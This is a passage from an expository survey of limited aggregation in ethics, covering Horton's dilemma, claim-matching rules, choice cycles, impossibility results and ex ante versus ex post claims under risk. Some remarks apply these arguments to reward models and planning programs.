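Tomlin also considers compromises between the two readings. One anchors by competition, then adds any claim at least as strong as one that already counts. Suppose the agent can save one person from death or eight from mild impairments. It saves the dying person, because the mild impairments are irrelevant. If a ninth person facing a mild impairment joins the dying person, her claim counts because it competes only with equally strong claims, so the eight claims on the other side now count too. The eight win by 120 to 115, and the dying person loses because someone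 joined her group. Tomlin suspects that every anchoring rule will fail one of his two principles. A rule with several anchors can treat equal claims differently, and a rule with one anchor lets a new claim change which of the others count.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) extends this criticism to every form of limited aggregation. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) reconstructs the argument using deaths, paraplegia, lost limbs and lost fingers. With the strengths used here, the argument runs as follows.

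1. The agent should save one person from death rather than any number from mild impairments, so it should save the one rather than 1,000.
2. It should save three people from severe impairments rather than one from death, by 120 to 100.
3. It should save 1,000 people from mild impairments rather than 100 from severe ones, by 15,000 to 4,000.
4. Suppose it must now choose between two combined groups. One contains the dying person and the 100 people facing severe impairments. The other contains the three people facing severe impairments and the 1,000 facing mild ones.
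5. If it saves the three and the 1,000, additions that favoured the dying person have made her lose. She won against the 1,000 when she was alone, and now loses after 100 people facing severe impairments have joined her and only three have joined the other side.
6. If it saves the dying person and the 100, then two groups that each lost separately win once they are combined.

Horton finds both results unacceptable and concludes that we should always aggregate. But never aggregating also avoids the dilemma. Leximin and the pure pairwise rule reject the second and third steps. They save the dying person rather than the three, and the 100 rather than the 1,000. They also give the matching verdict when the groups are combined. The argument therefore supports adding up claims only for someone who already accepts that enough severe impairments can outweigh a death.

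The two results violate different principles. Saving the three and the 1,000 violates van Gils and Tomlin's *Principle of Net Addition*, under which adding equally strong claims to both sides can't count against the side that receives more of them. Saving the dying person and the 100 violates *Weak Additivity*, the principle that if A is preferable to B and C to D, then A and C together are preferable to B and D together.

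Hart argues that no version of limited aggregation can satisfy Weak Additivity. If the same four groups are paired differently, the dying person wins against the 1,000 and the 100 win against the three, so Weak Additivity requires the agent to save the dying person and the 100. With the original pairs, it required the agent to save the three and the 1,000. The agent can't do both, so a defender of limited aggregation must give up Weak Additivity anyway, and gains nothing by giving up Net Addition too. Steuwer makes the same point with different cases in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*.

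This shows that defenders of limited aggregation must accept one particular drawback rather than choose between two. It doesn't show that the drawback is acceptable, and someone who finds Weak Additivity compelling could treat Hart's proof as a shorter refutation of limited aggregation.

### Defending the anchor

Mann's *The Relevance View* (2020) argues that limited aggregation is internally sound once its principles are clarified. She defends anchoring by competition, so she has to reject Tomlin's version of Equal Consideration. She distinguishes strong and weak forms of a dominance principle, as she does for Equal Consideration, and notes that Horton relies on something like the strong form. Her doctoral thesis, whose abstract appeared in a journal in 2026, also defends limited aggregation against Tomlin, but develops new versions of it to avoid ARC's shortcomings.

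A defender of anchoring by competition can say that relevance is a relation between competitors. The agent applies the same test to two people facing the same mild impairment, but their positions differ if one competes with someone facing a severe impairment and the other with someone facing death. This answer is reasonable when the additions are equal, but less convincing when one person's mild impairment decides the outcome against a billion people facing the same impairment.

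### Matching claims in sequence

Van Gils's procedure, *sequential claims-matching*, avoids fixing one anchor for the whole decision. It builds on Victor Tadros's idea of *local relevance*, according to which a claim can be irrelevant to one competing claim but still count against another.

1. Find the strongest kind of claim on either side, and set aside equal numbers of these claims from both sides.
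2. If any are left, check whether the other side has relevant claims that together outweigh them. If not, save the side with the claims left over.
3. If so, set aside the remaining strongest claims along with enough relevant claims to match them.
4. Repeat with the strongest claims that remain, until only one side has any left.

With 21 mild impairments on each side of the original choice, the death matches two and a half severe impairments. The remaining seven and a half severe impairments match 20 of the 21 mild ones in the dying person's group. That leaves one mild impairment in that group against 21 in the other, so the agent still saves the ten. In the lifeboat case, the death and some of the 100 mild impairments match all ten severe ones, so the crew keeps going.

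But in Horton's combined choice, the procedure matches the dying person with the three people facing severe impairments. The 1,000 mild impairments then outweigh the 100 severe ones, so the agent helps neither the dying person nor the 100, which violates Net Addition.

The procedure also leaves open which relevant claims to match first, and van Gils shows that this can decide the outcome. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the one it is matched with, and the two sides have these claims:

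- *First group:* one claim of 32, two of 8 and four of 4.
- *Second group:* three claims of 16 and twenty of 1.

The claim of 32 matches two of the 16s. The third 16 could match either the two 8s or the four 4s. If it matches the 8s, the twenty claims of 1 are relevant to the remaining 4s and outweigh them by 20 to 16, so the second group wins. If it matches the 4s, the claims of 1 are irrelevant to the remaining 8s, so the first group wins. An engineer who implemented the procedure would have to choose between these matchings, and might do so unintentionally by picking a sorting routine for its speed.

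### Giving the strongest claim a veto

Steuwer's rule, *Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims*, also balances claims from the strongest downwards, and balances them against each other only if they are mutually relevant. But it adds a veto, which lets a person with a strong claim exclude any kind of claim irrelevant to hers if counting it would cause her to lose.

Suppose two deaths and one severe impairment compete with five severe impairments and three mild ones. The two deaths balance the five severe impairments, and the three mild impairments outweigh the remaining severe one by 45 to 40. Local relevance alone would therefore save the second group. Steuwer thinks this would be disrespectful to the two dying people, who would lose for the sake of mild impairments. On this view they can veto those claims, so the agent saves the first group.

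In Horton's combined choice, the dying person can veto the claims of the 1,000 people with mild impairments, so the agent should help her and the 100. The veto also applies to a case of Kamm's, in which an agent can save either one person's life or a second person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. Sequential matching sets the two deaths aside and favors saving the second person because the agent can then also cure the sore throat. Leximin gives the same result if the two deaths are equally bad. Under Steuwer's rule, the sore throat doesn't count, so the agent may save either person, or perhaps must give them equal chances.

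Steuwer accepts that adding equally strong claims to both sides can change the verdict. Suppose two deaths and three mild impairments compete with six severe impairments. Counting the mild impairments helps the dying people, who have no reason to veto them, so the first group wins by 245 to 240. Now add one death to each side. The dying person in the second group can veto the mild impairments, and without them her group wins by 340 to 300. Steuwer argues that the agent can no longer justify letting the mild impairments decide, since they would now make a dying person lose. It is still uncomfortable that adding two people with identical claims, one on each side, reverses the outcome.

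### Matching the closest claims

Hart's *Match by Closeness* rule matches each claim with the relevant claim nearest to it in strength. In Horton's combined choice, the three people facing severe impairments match three of the 100 with the same condition. No relevant claim is left to match the dying person's, so she and the rest of the 100 win. Hart argues that the rule always respects Net Addition, because when equally strong claims join both sides, the side that receives fewer has all of its new claims matched.

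Hart justifies this by arguing that people who lose are owed a respectful explanation. It is better to tell someone facing paraplegia that the agent is saving others from paraplegia than that it is saving others from losing a finger. When the groups are separate, the agent has to compare a death with severe impairments because no closer comparison is available. Combining the groups makes a closer one possible, which is why Hart thinks Weak Additivity can fail. He gives the example of a football team that has the better player in every position and still loses to a team that plays well together.

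Hart doesn't think every failure of additivity can be excused in this way. Net Addition concerns additions that are at least as good for one side in every respect, so nothing explains why that side should lose. But in the combined choice, one side gains more claims and the other gains stronger ones.

The table applies each rule to the three cases. All of the rules violate Weak Additivity, so the last column lists what else they give up.

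| Rule | One death or ten severe, with 21 mild added to each | Lifeboat, after a dying person joins the 100 | Horton's combined choice | Also gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring by competition | Saves the one's group | Keeps going | Saves the dying person and the 100 | Equal Consideration, Net Addition |
| Anchoring by strength | Saves the ten's group | Turns around | Saves the dying person and the 100 | Addition |
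| Sequential matching | Saves the ten's group | Keeps going | Saves the three and the 1,000 | Net Addition |
| Steuwer's hybrid rule | Saves the ten's group | Keeps going | Saves the dying person and the 100 | That equal additions never change a verdict |
| Match by Closeness | Saves the ten's group | Keeps going | Saves the dying person and the 100 | Nothing further, according to Hart |

### One decision or two

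Because limited aggregation violates Weak Additivity, an agent's verdict can depend on whether it makes decisions together or separately. Suppose a hospital's allocation system receives two requests, one to choose between the dying person and the three, and the other to choose between the 100 and the 1,000. If it handles them separately, it treats the three and then the 1,000. If an administrator combines the requests into the two packages from Horton's argument, most of the rules in the table treat the dying person and the 100 instead. Whoever assembles the packages can therefore determine who is treated without changing anyone's condition or the agent's rule. This can't happen with the plain sum, leximin or the pure pairwise rule when the requests affect different people.

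Horton illustrates the problem with a case in which who lives would depend on the length of your arms. There are two pairs of buttons. Each button saves one group, and you may press one button in each pair. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should press the button for the three and then the button for the 1,000. If your arms were slightly longer, you could press the buttons for the dying person and the 100 at the same time.

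Hart replies that reach is irrelevant. If you can choose freely within each pair, you have two separate decisions, even if you press both buttons at once. You have one decision only if a choice in one pair restricts the other, for instance if saving the 1,000 disables the button that would save the dying person. Saving the 1,000 would then mean leaving someone to die in order to prevent mild impairments, which limited aggregation forbids.

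This works for the buttons but is harder to apply to an agent with a budget. Money spent on one patient is unavailable for the next, so nearly every choice restricts another. Applied strictly, Hart's test would treat a whole year's spending as a single decision, including spending on patients who haven't fallen ill yet. If the agent is free to choose within each pair but considers all four combinations together, its pairwise verdicts form a cycle.

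*Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu, 2021) discusses Horton's related argument about risk and multiple decisions. Wu shows that the problem Horton raises arises even without risk, and traces it to a conflict between limited aggregation and certain principles about choices made over time. He rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with common intuitions about when people may favour themselves. Rejecting them may excuse a person whose separate choices conflict with one another, but a designer still has to decide when the agent should group its decisions.

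Many health budgets don't involve a choice between two groups. If a clinic can treat any 100 of its 1,000 patients, it can treat any two of them together, so on a literal reading of ARC's second clause, no two patients' claims compete. Tomlin argues that many policy decisions are like this and that limited aggregation gives no guidance about them, while Mann argues that it can be extended to cover them. If a scheduling program first divides the patients into two lists and lets the agent treat only one list, the claims of patients on different lists do compete, and ARC's verdict depends on how the program drew up the lists.

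## Three or more options: cycles and changing menus

ARC can produce a cycle once an agent has three groups to choose among. Suppose the agent can help only one of them: a dying person, ten people facing severe impairments, or a hundred people facing mild ones. With claims of strength 100, 40 and 15 and a relevance threshold of one third, ARC settles each pair as follows.

| Choice | Totals of relevant claims | Agent helps |
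|---|---|---|
| One death or ten severe impairments | 100 and 400 | The ten |
| Ten severe or a hundred mild impairments | 400 and 1,500 | The hundred |
| One death or a hundred mild impairments | 100 and 0 | The one |

Whichever group the agent helps, it would have helped some other group instead if those two had been the only options. An agent that looks for an option that beats all the others will therefore find none. This problem arises even in a single choice. Over a series of trades, cyclic preferences may also let someone exploit the agent, which philosophers call a money pump.

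ARC still selects an option, because Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest competing claim anywhere on the menu. When one option is to help a dying person, the mild impairments don't count, so the totals are 100, 400 and 0, and the agent helps the ten.

Now suppose that the dying person moves out of reach. The agent wasn't going to save her anyway, but its decision changes. The mild impairments now compete only with severe ones, so they all count, and the hundred win by 1,500 to 400. This menu dependence violates a condition that economists call Basic Contraction Consistency, or Alpha, which requires the best option on a menu to remain the best when another option is removed.

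### Describing an option by what it leaves undone

Derek Parfit, Alastair Norcross and John Halstead have all raised versions of this objection. Voorhoeve replies that treating a hundred mild impairments while leaving a dying person's claim unmet is a different option from treating them when nobody is dying. If we describe each option together with the claims it leaves unmet, the agent never reverses its choice between the same two options.

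Tomlin finds such replies convincing and points out that a utilitarian needs the same reply. Suppose an agent must give a prize to Ana, Ben or Cleo. Other people would be happiest if Ana won, less happy if Ben won and least happy if Cleo won, but Cleo would be miserable if she lost to Ana, though not if she lost to Ben. If the agent compares two candidates at a time by total happiness, it should choose Ana over Ben, Ben over Cleo, and Cleo over Ana. The utilitarian can avoid the cycle by treating "Ana wins and Cleo is miserable" as a different option from "Ana wins and Ben loses".

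However, the utilitarian's new description records a difference in how happy someone is, while Voorhoeve's records only whose claims go unmet. As Tomlin concludes, the dispute is about what is morally relevant. If we could redescribe options without limit, any pattern of choices would count as consistent, so Voorhoeve needs a reason why an unmet claim should change how the agent treats everyone else. His reason is again respect for the person with the most at stake. The agent needn't save that person, but shouldn't pass them over for irrelevant claims.

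In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve two problems that arise from this cyclic pattern of choice. According to Van Gils, Privitera's objection is that Voorhoeve's permissible personal perspective is implausible when three or more groups compete.

The reply is also easier to defend for a rule about choices than for one about outcomes. Tomlin notes that someone who applies limited aggregation to the value of outcomes, as Temkin does, has to deny that "better than" is transitive, which is a much larger concession than denying that "ought to be chosen over" is transitive.

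Even if the reply succeeds morally, menu dependence causes trouble for planning programs, which often save time by discarding any option that loses to another. This is safe with leximin or a sum, because an option that loses to another can't be the best. With ARC, a program might compare helping the dying person with helping the ten, discard the first option, and then compare the ten with the hundred. It would help the hundred, although ARC requires helping the ten when all three options are available. Someone who controls the menu could also change the decision by adding an option that the agent will refuse.

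### Must a claim count against everyone or no one?

Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, thinks Voorhoeve has answered the charge of inconsistency, but objects to testing relevance against the whole menu. In a version of her case with the present numbers, the agent can choose between three groups:

- one dying person;
- ten people facing severe impairments;
- nine people facing severe impairments and 1,000 facing mild ones.

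In pairwise comparisons, the largest group beats both of the others. Its nine severe impairments outweigh the death by 360 to 100, and its 1,000 mild impairments easily make up for having one fewer severe impairment than the group of ten. But when all three groups are options, an agent following ARC ignores the mild impairments because someone is dying, and helps the ten, by 400 to 360. Mann thinks that once the agent has good reason not to save the dying person, the mild impairments should count in choosing between the other two groups. Respect for the dying person may require only that the agent not weigh mild impairments against her claim.

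Mann's other objection concerns people who could end up at more than two welfare levels. ARC needs a single figure for what each person stands to gain. She argues that every way of choosing this figure fails in some cases, and she considers three.

- **The gain from the person's worst available level.** One option leaves one person in full health at 100 and a million others with headaches at 99. Another lets the one die and puts the million at 100. The last kills everyone. Because the million could have died, their claims are now 99 under the first option and 100 under the second. They all count, so the agent lets the one person die to cure headaches.
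- **The gain from each available level to the next.** The agent can bring a dying person to any whole level from 1 to 100, or cure a million headaches. Her claim splits into 100 claims of strength 1, each no stronger than a claim to be free of a headache, and the agent again lets her die.
- **The shortfall from the person's best available level.** The options are (9.99999, 100), (10, 90) and (100, 0), where the first figure is one person's level and the second is the level of each of a million others. The one person's shortfall is about 90 under both of the first two options, which makes shortfalls of 10 irrelevant. The agent therefore takes 10 units from each of a million people to give one person 0.00001.

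Deleting options that are worse for everyone wouldn't fix the first measure. Mann adds a survivor who has a headache unless everyone else dies, so the catastrophe is slightly better for that person and stays on the menu. The third measure also affects rules that don't add anything up. Fleurbaey and colleagues define complaints as shortfalls of this kind, and an agent that minimized the strongest complaint would also choose (10, 90).

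Mann concludes that the reasons in these cases are *binary contrastive*. The fact that an option would cure a headache can be a reason to choose it rather than one particular alternative, but not a reason to choose it overall. So within the same decision, a mild impairment can count against a severe one but not against a death. This also removes the ambiguity about gains, since each person has at most two levels when we compare two options. But no single number can then represent how strongly the claims support an option, because that depends on the alternative.

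### Choosing from a cycle

If all comparisons are pairwise, an agent can choose an option that loses to none of the others, if one exists. If the options form a cycle, so that each loses to another, the agent needs another rule.

In *Is close enough good enough?*, Brown (2019) surveys formally precise versions of limited aggregation, under the name "Close Enough View", and proposes a new one. As Mann describes it, Brown's rule treats one option as at least as good as another if a chain of pairwise verdicts leads from the first to the second. In a three-way cycle, chains connect every option to every other, so the agent may choose any of them. Brown argues that the options are on a par, since each beats one alternative and loses to one. The rule also satisfies *Expansion Consistency*, the condition that an agent who may choose A may also choose any option at least as good as A.

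Mann objects that this permits the agent to treat the mild impairments and let the dying person die, which limited aggregation was supposed to forbid. She adds that any rule that uses only the pairwise rankings will have the same problem, because those rankings don't distinguish the three options. Her own rule also considers how badly each option loses, much as a boxing tournament might treat a knockout as worse than a defeat on points.

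1. If there is an option that no other option beats, choose it.
2. If not, narrow the menu to the cycle or cycles at the top, meaning the smallest sets of options that no option outside the set beats.
3. For each option left, take each of the others that beats it, and add up the claims satisfied by the losing option that are relevant against the winner. Record the lowest of these totals.
4. Choose the option with the highest recorded total.

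In the original cycle, saving the dying person loses to saving the ten, though her claim of 100 still counts against theirs. Saving the ten loses to treating the hundred, though the ten's claims count for 400. Treating the hundred loses to saving the dying person, and the hundred's claims don't count against hers. The agent therefore saves the ten.

An alternative is to measure each defeat by its margin. Mann shows that this can favor the weakest claims, as it does here. The ten beat the dying person by 300, the hundred beat the ten by 1,100, and the dying person beats the hundred by 100. The hundred suffer the narrowest defeat because that margin reflects just one person's claim.

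Mann's rule gives better verdicts than whole-menu ARC in her counterexamples, where some option is unbeaten, but it doesn't remove menu dependence. If the dying person moves out of reach, treating the hundred becomes unbeaten and the agent switches to it, as before.

### Why no ranking combines a little of each

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that, under fairly weak conditions, no ranking can aggregate in some cases and refuse to in others without creating cycles. Sakamoto states the conditions formally. The ranking must be transitive, but it needn't rank every pair of options. No such ranking satisfies all five of the following conditions.

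- **Weak Pareto:** an option is better if everyone is better off.
- **Pigou–Dalton:** moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one doesn't make things worse if the total stays the same and the first person doesn't end up below the second.
- **Replication invariance:** copying every person the same number of times doesn't change the ranking of two options.
- **Minimal aggregation:** for at least one population size, a small enough loss to any one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough. The amounts may depend on the options, but each gain must exceed the loss.
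- **Minimal non-aggregation:** there are a poverty line, a higher wealth line, and a gain α larger than a loss β, such that giving the poorest person at least α is acceptable even if any number of the richest lose up to β each. She must still be at or below the poverty line afterwards, and the losers must start at or above the wealth line and remain the richest.

A numerical example shows how they conflict. Let the poverty line be 10, the wealth line 50, α 5 and β 1. Start with one person at 3 and nine people at 90, and suppose that minimal aggregation allows the agent to lower the first person to 2 in order to raise the other nine to 92.

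1. By replication invariance, 20 people at 2 and 180 at 92 is at least as good as 20 at 3 and 180 at 90.
2. By minimal non-aggregation, the agent may raise one of the 20 from 2 to 7 at a cost of 1 unit to each of the 180.
3. By Pigou–Dalton, it may share those 5 units equally among the 20, which leaves each of them at 2.25.
4. If it repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, the 20 poor people are at 2.75 and the 180 rich people at 89.

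By transitivity, this final state is at least as good as one with 20 people at 3 and 180 at 90. But everyone is worse off in the final state, which contradicts weak Pareto. In each round, every rich person loses a full unit while each poor person gains only a quarter of a unit. With more copies of the population, each poor person would gain even less, so the same argument works for any size of gain and loss.

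Each of the rules discussed so far avoids the contradiction by giving something up.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Plain sum, sum of square roots | Minimal non-aggregation |
| Maximin, leximin | Minimal aggregation |
| Geometric Gini | Replication invariance |
| ARC, pure pairwise claims | Transitivity |

The pure pairwise rule satisfies minimal aggregation, in the last row, even though it never adds claims. If everyone else gains much more than one person loses, each of them has a stronger claim than she does, so the rule accepts her loss.

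The pairwise rule can cycle with only three people. Suppose the options are A = (2, 2, 2), B = (5, 0, 0) and C = (3, 3, 0), and the strength of a person's claim is the size of their gain. B beats A, because the first person gains 3 from B while the others each gain only 2 from A. C beats B, because the second person gains 3 from C while the first gains only 2 from B. But A beats C, because the third person gains 2 from A while the others each gain only 1 from C.

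Non-aggregative rules can therefore still produce cycles. Leximin avoids them because it also doesn't use the size of anyone's gain or loss. It sorts each option's welfare levels independently of the other options, so it ranks A first, C second and B third, and A stays first if B is unavailable. The drawback of this consistency is the resource sinks described earlier.

Sakamoto shows that giving up replication invariance, as the geometric Gini rule does, allows only some kinds of aggregation. Under *quantitative aggregation*, there is a fixed number m such that, in every population larger than m, large enough gains to m or more people justify a small loss to one. Quantitative aggregation conflicts with minimal non-aggregation and weak Pareto, even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton. Under *ratio aggregation*, the people who gain must make up a fixed share of the population. Ratio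 aggregation is compatible with minimal non-aggregation, strong Pareto and anonymity.

Oddly, under the ratio version, people whom a decision doesn't affect can change whether it is justified. If the required share is 90 per cent, then in a village of 100, gains to 90 people can justify one person's loss. If 10,000 unaffected people move in, those gains no longer justify the loss. A designer who chose such a rule would have to decide who belongs to the agent's population, even among people with nothing at stake.

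Sakamoto also proves that leximin is the only transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, replication invariance and a stronger form of non-aggregation, which has no poverty or wealth line. This condition requires that, for any gain to one person, there be some smaller loss that any number of people should bear for her sake, provided they all remain better off than she is. It seems much milder than Hammond equity, which allows large losses for the sake of tiny gains, but adding replication invariance makes it strong enough, with the other axioms, to single out leximin.

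### What a single score cannot represent

An agent that gives each outcome a fixed score and chooses the one with the highest score can't follow ARC. Its ranking is transitive, so it must violate one of the five conditions above. Letting the agent leave some pairs unranked wouldn't avoid this, since the impossibility result doesn't assume a complete ranking.

A reward model that learns from pairwise choices inherits this limit. The standard model described earlier, called Bradley–Terry, turns the difference between two options' scores into a probability that people choose x over y:

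1 / (1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))).

No three scores can fit the cycle, because the ten would need a higher score than the dying person, the hundred a higher score than the ten, and the dying person a higher score than the hundred. If the training data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, and people always follow ARC, the best fit gives all three options the same score and so predicts a 50% chance of choosing either option in any pair.

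Uneven data produce a worse error. Suppose people still follow ARC every time, but make 100 comparisons between the dying person and the ten, 100 between the ten and the hundred, and only 10 between the dying person and the hundred. The best-fitting scores now put the hundred first, the ten next and the dying person last. The model predicts that people would treat the hundred rather than save the dying person about 99 per cent of the time, although they chose to save the dying person in all 10 of those comparisons. An optimizer trained on these scores would let people die to treat mild impairments because the engineers had collected little data on that choice.

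One way to avoid cycles is to score options afresh on each menu. Whole-menu ARC does this. It gives the ten a score of 400 and the hundred a score of either 0 or 1,500, depending on whether anyone is dying. Reinforcement learning allows this if the description of the agent's situation includes its other options. But the agent then can't reuse a score from one menu on another, and it has to know about the dying person even when it isn't going to save her.

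Another approach ranks outcomes transitively but doesn't always choose the best one. *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020) proposes a more modest form of limited aggregation, in which very strong individual claims sometimes rule out bringing about the best outcome. An engineer could use an ordinary sum as the value function and add a separate test for such claims. The ranking by sum would never cycle, but the agent's choices might, because the test depends on whose claims are at stake.

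### Lotteries that no option beats

A learning system can also do without scores by training a model that takes two options and predicts which one people prefer. Its predictions don't have to form a ranking. The system then treats the choice as a game in which two players each pick an option, and the one whose option people prefer wins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery over the options does at least as well as any opponent on average. Researchers at Google DeepMind applied this idea to language models in 2023 and called it Nash learning from human feedback.

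If people always follow ARC, every defeat in the cycle is unanimous, and the lottery gives each option a probability of one third. No option beats this lottery on average, because each wins against one of the others and loses to the other. But the agent has a one-in-three chance of treating the mild impairments while someone dies, so Mann's objection to Brown applies here. Her argument about pairwise rankings also implies that better predictions wouldn't help. To distinguish the options, the system would need data about the claims behind each verdict, or about what people choose when all three options are available.

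Suppose an engineer uses the margins between total claims instead of wins and losses. In the lottery that no option beats, each option's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two. With margins of 300, 1,100 and 100, the agent saves the dying person with probability 73 per cent, helps the ten with probability 7 per cent, and treats the hundred with probability 20 per cent.

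Enlarging the mildly impaired group from 100 to 1,000 people then reduces its chance of treatment from 20 to 2 per cent. The ten now lose to this group by so much that the lottery hardly ever selects them, and without the ten as rivals, the dying person almost always wins.

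## Risk: claims judged by prospects or by outcomes

In most cases so far, the agent knew what each option would do. When it knows only how likely each outcome is, it can measure people's claims in two ways. *Ex ante*, a claim depends on a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small risk of death gives her a small claim. *Ex post*, a claim depends on what she ends up with, so someone who will die has a full-strength claim even if nobody yet knows who she is.

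Suppose an agent can either save one identified person from certain death or remove an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of a million others. If the agent saves the one, about 1,000 of the million will die, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100.

If certain death gives someone a claim of 100, each of the million has an ex ante claim of 0.1. The pure pairwise rule therefore favours the identified person. So does ARC, because claims this small fall far below its relevance threshold. Leximin applied to expected welfare also favours him, because the lowest expected welfare is 99.9 if the agent saves him and 0 if it doesn't.

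Ex post, about 1,000 of the million will have claims of 100, which ARC adds up to about 100,000. Leximin and the pairwise rule also favour the million, because equally bad deaths tie and more people die if the agent saves the one. The plain sum is 100,000 against 100 both ex ante and ex post, because discounting claims before adding them gives the same expected total as adding them in each outcome.

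### The case for judging prospects

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante method with a case that Rüger (2018) sets out and criticizes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless the agent picks one of two vaccines and gives it to all of them. The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg in each. The second gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.

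If life with a paralysed leg is worth 80 and full health 100, a child can expect 80 from the first vaccine and 99.9 from the second. Every guardian who cared only about their own child would choose the second. But an agent that minimizes the strongest ex post complaint would choose the first, because about 1,000 children will die if it chooses the second.

Frick concludes that the agent should respect the *ex ante Pareto principle*, under which an option is better if it gives everyone higher expected welfare. The agent can then tell every child's family, including the families of those who die, that it did what was best for that child given what it knew.

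Frick also compares people one at a time when their prospects conflict. An agent that can either save Ann from certain death or cut Bob's risk of death from 3 to 1 per cent should clearly save Ann. Adding 99 people in Bob's position doesn't strengthen Bob's claim, so Frick thinks the agent should still save Ann, even though helping the other 100 people would prevent two deaths on average.

This reasoning leads to extreme results with larger numbers. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will kill a trillion people chosen at random from a quintillion. Each person's risk of death is one in a million, so an ex ante agent would save one man's left hand rather than stop the lottery.

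Frick accepts that ex ante claims can't be the whole of morality, and adds reasons to promote people's welfare in general, which can outweigh those claims when many more lives are at stake. Francis replies that if these reasons simply add up, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. If they add up only when the harms are serious enough, they already amount to a theory of limited aggregation under risk, and it is unclear why ex ante claims are also needed.

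### How ignorance brings back the sum

An ex ante verdict can also change when the agent learns who is in which position, even if the possible harms stay the same. In one of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. The agent must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will permanently disfigure each hostage. On Rüger's scale, death is 0, disfigurement is 9.5 and full health is 10.

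If the agent can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, it protects her, since no other claim is nearly as strong as hers. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each expects 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante agent lets him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

The number of hostages now affects the decision in the way these rules are supposed to prevent. With n people behind thick glass, each hostage's expected loss is 10/(n + 1) if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 0.5n/(n + 1) if he shoots at the others. The first loss is smaller when n exceeds 20, which is also when the total harm from disfigurement exceeds the harm of one death.

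When an agent can't tell people apart, everyone has the same expected welfare, equal to the expected average for the population. Leximin on expected welfare then selects the option with the highest expected average, which for a fixed population is also the option with the highest expected total. An engineer who removed names and histories from an agent's records to protect privacy could therefore turn a leximin agent into one that maximizes the sum.

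### The case for judging outcomes

Defenders of the ex post method say that an agent's ignorance of who the victim is shouldn't weaken the victim's claim. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case from Michael Otsuka in which a government must release a hazard over Florida or California. In Florida, Bob Johnson would lose a leg. In California, the hazard would kill exactly one of forty million people, the one with unusual genes that make it lethal. No Californian has more than a tiny ex ante claim, but one of them is already certain to die if the government chooses California.

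Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that we should decide as we would with full information. In the million-person case, the agent knows that if it had a list of the thousand victims, it would choose to help the million. Since it would make the same choice whatever names were on the list, it doesn't need to see them.

The argument is less helpful when full information might support either option. Suppose that either all of the million die or none do, and the chance that they all die is one in a thousand. With full information, the agent would save the identified person in 999 cases out of 1,000. It needs a way to weigh those cases against the one in which a million people die.

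Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, distinguishes several ways to limit aggregation when outcomes are uncertain. One assigns claims to ranks, such as whoever ends up worst off or second worst off, and discounts each claim by the chance that the person in that rank is harmed. Another determines which claims are relevant in each possible outcome separately, then weights the relevant claims by probability and adds them up.

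Francis proposes a hybrid in which a claim's relevance depends on how badly the person might be harmed, however unlikely the harm is. But the claim's contribution to the total, and its power to exclude other people's claims, depend on the person's expected loss.

The table applies these methods, combined with ARC, to four choices. A death has strength 100, a headache 1, and the relevance threshold is one third.

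| Method | One certain death or a million independent risks | One certain death or a shared risk to a million | One unidentified death among a million people, or headaches | A 99% risk of death to one known person, or headaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante claims | Saves the one | Saves the one | Cures even one headache | Prevents the risk of death |
| Ex post, by rank | Helps the million | Saves the one | Prevents the death | Prevents the risk of death |
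| Ex post, by outcome | Helps the million | Helps the million | Prevents the death | Cures the headaches once there are more than 9,900 |
| Francis's hybrid | Helps the million | Helps the million | Cures the headaches once there are 101 | Prevents the risk of death |
| Plain sum | Helps the million | Helps the million | Cures the headaches once there are 101 | Cures the headaches once there are 100 |

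In the third column, the ex ante rule gives a harsher verdict than the sum does. Each of the million people has a claim of only 0.0001, so relieving a single headache takes priority over preventing a death that would otherwise certainly happen to one of them.

Testing relevance outcome by outcome fails because of the 1 per cent of cases in which the known person would survive anyway. In those cases nothing competes with the headaches, so they all count. Enough of them outweigh a 99 per cent risk of death, and the finite exchange rate returns. The agent could instead compare claims across outcomes, but if it didn't discount them for improbability, a remote chance of someone's death would exclude every minor claim. Steuwer argues that neither version is plausible.

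### Does it matter who else is at risk?

Francis argues that ex post methods fail to treat people separately. In one example, ninety-nine million people each hold one of the hundred million tickets in a lottery that kills whoever holds the winning ticket. An agent can either stop the lottery or prevent ninety-nine million other people from breaking a finger. If only one person, Bill, held a ticket, the broken fingers would clearly count, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. On an ex post view, the broken fingers stop counting when the other ticket holders join Bill, although his risk hasn't changed.

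Joe Horton objects to views like Francis's because of the third column. He finds it bizarre to give an identified life absolute priority over trivial harms but let trivial harms outweigh a death when we don't know who will die. Francis answers with the example of making in-flight entertainment systems. If air pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year. Few people think this obviously means we should stop making them. The case for stopping would be much stronger if production leaked a chemical sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

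This is evidence that people react differently to the two cases, but it doesn't show that they should. Steuwer distinguishes, on principle, risks that reflect only our ignorance from risks that reflect real chance. On his view, the Californian with the unusual genes has a full-strength claim because her fate is already settled. If a truly random process were to select the victim, each Californian would have only a tiny claim.

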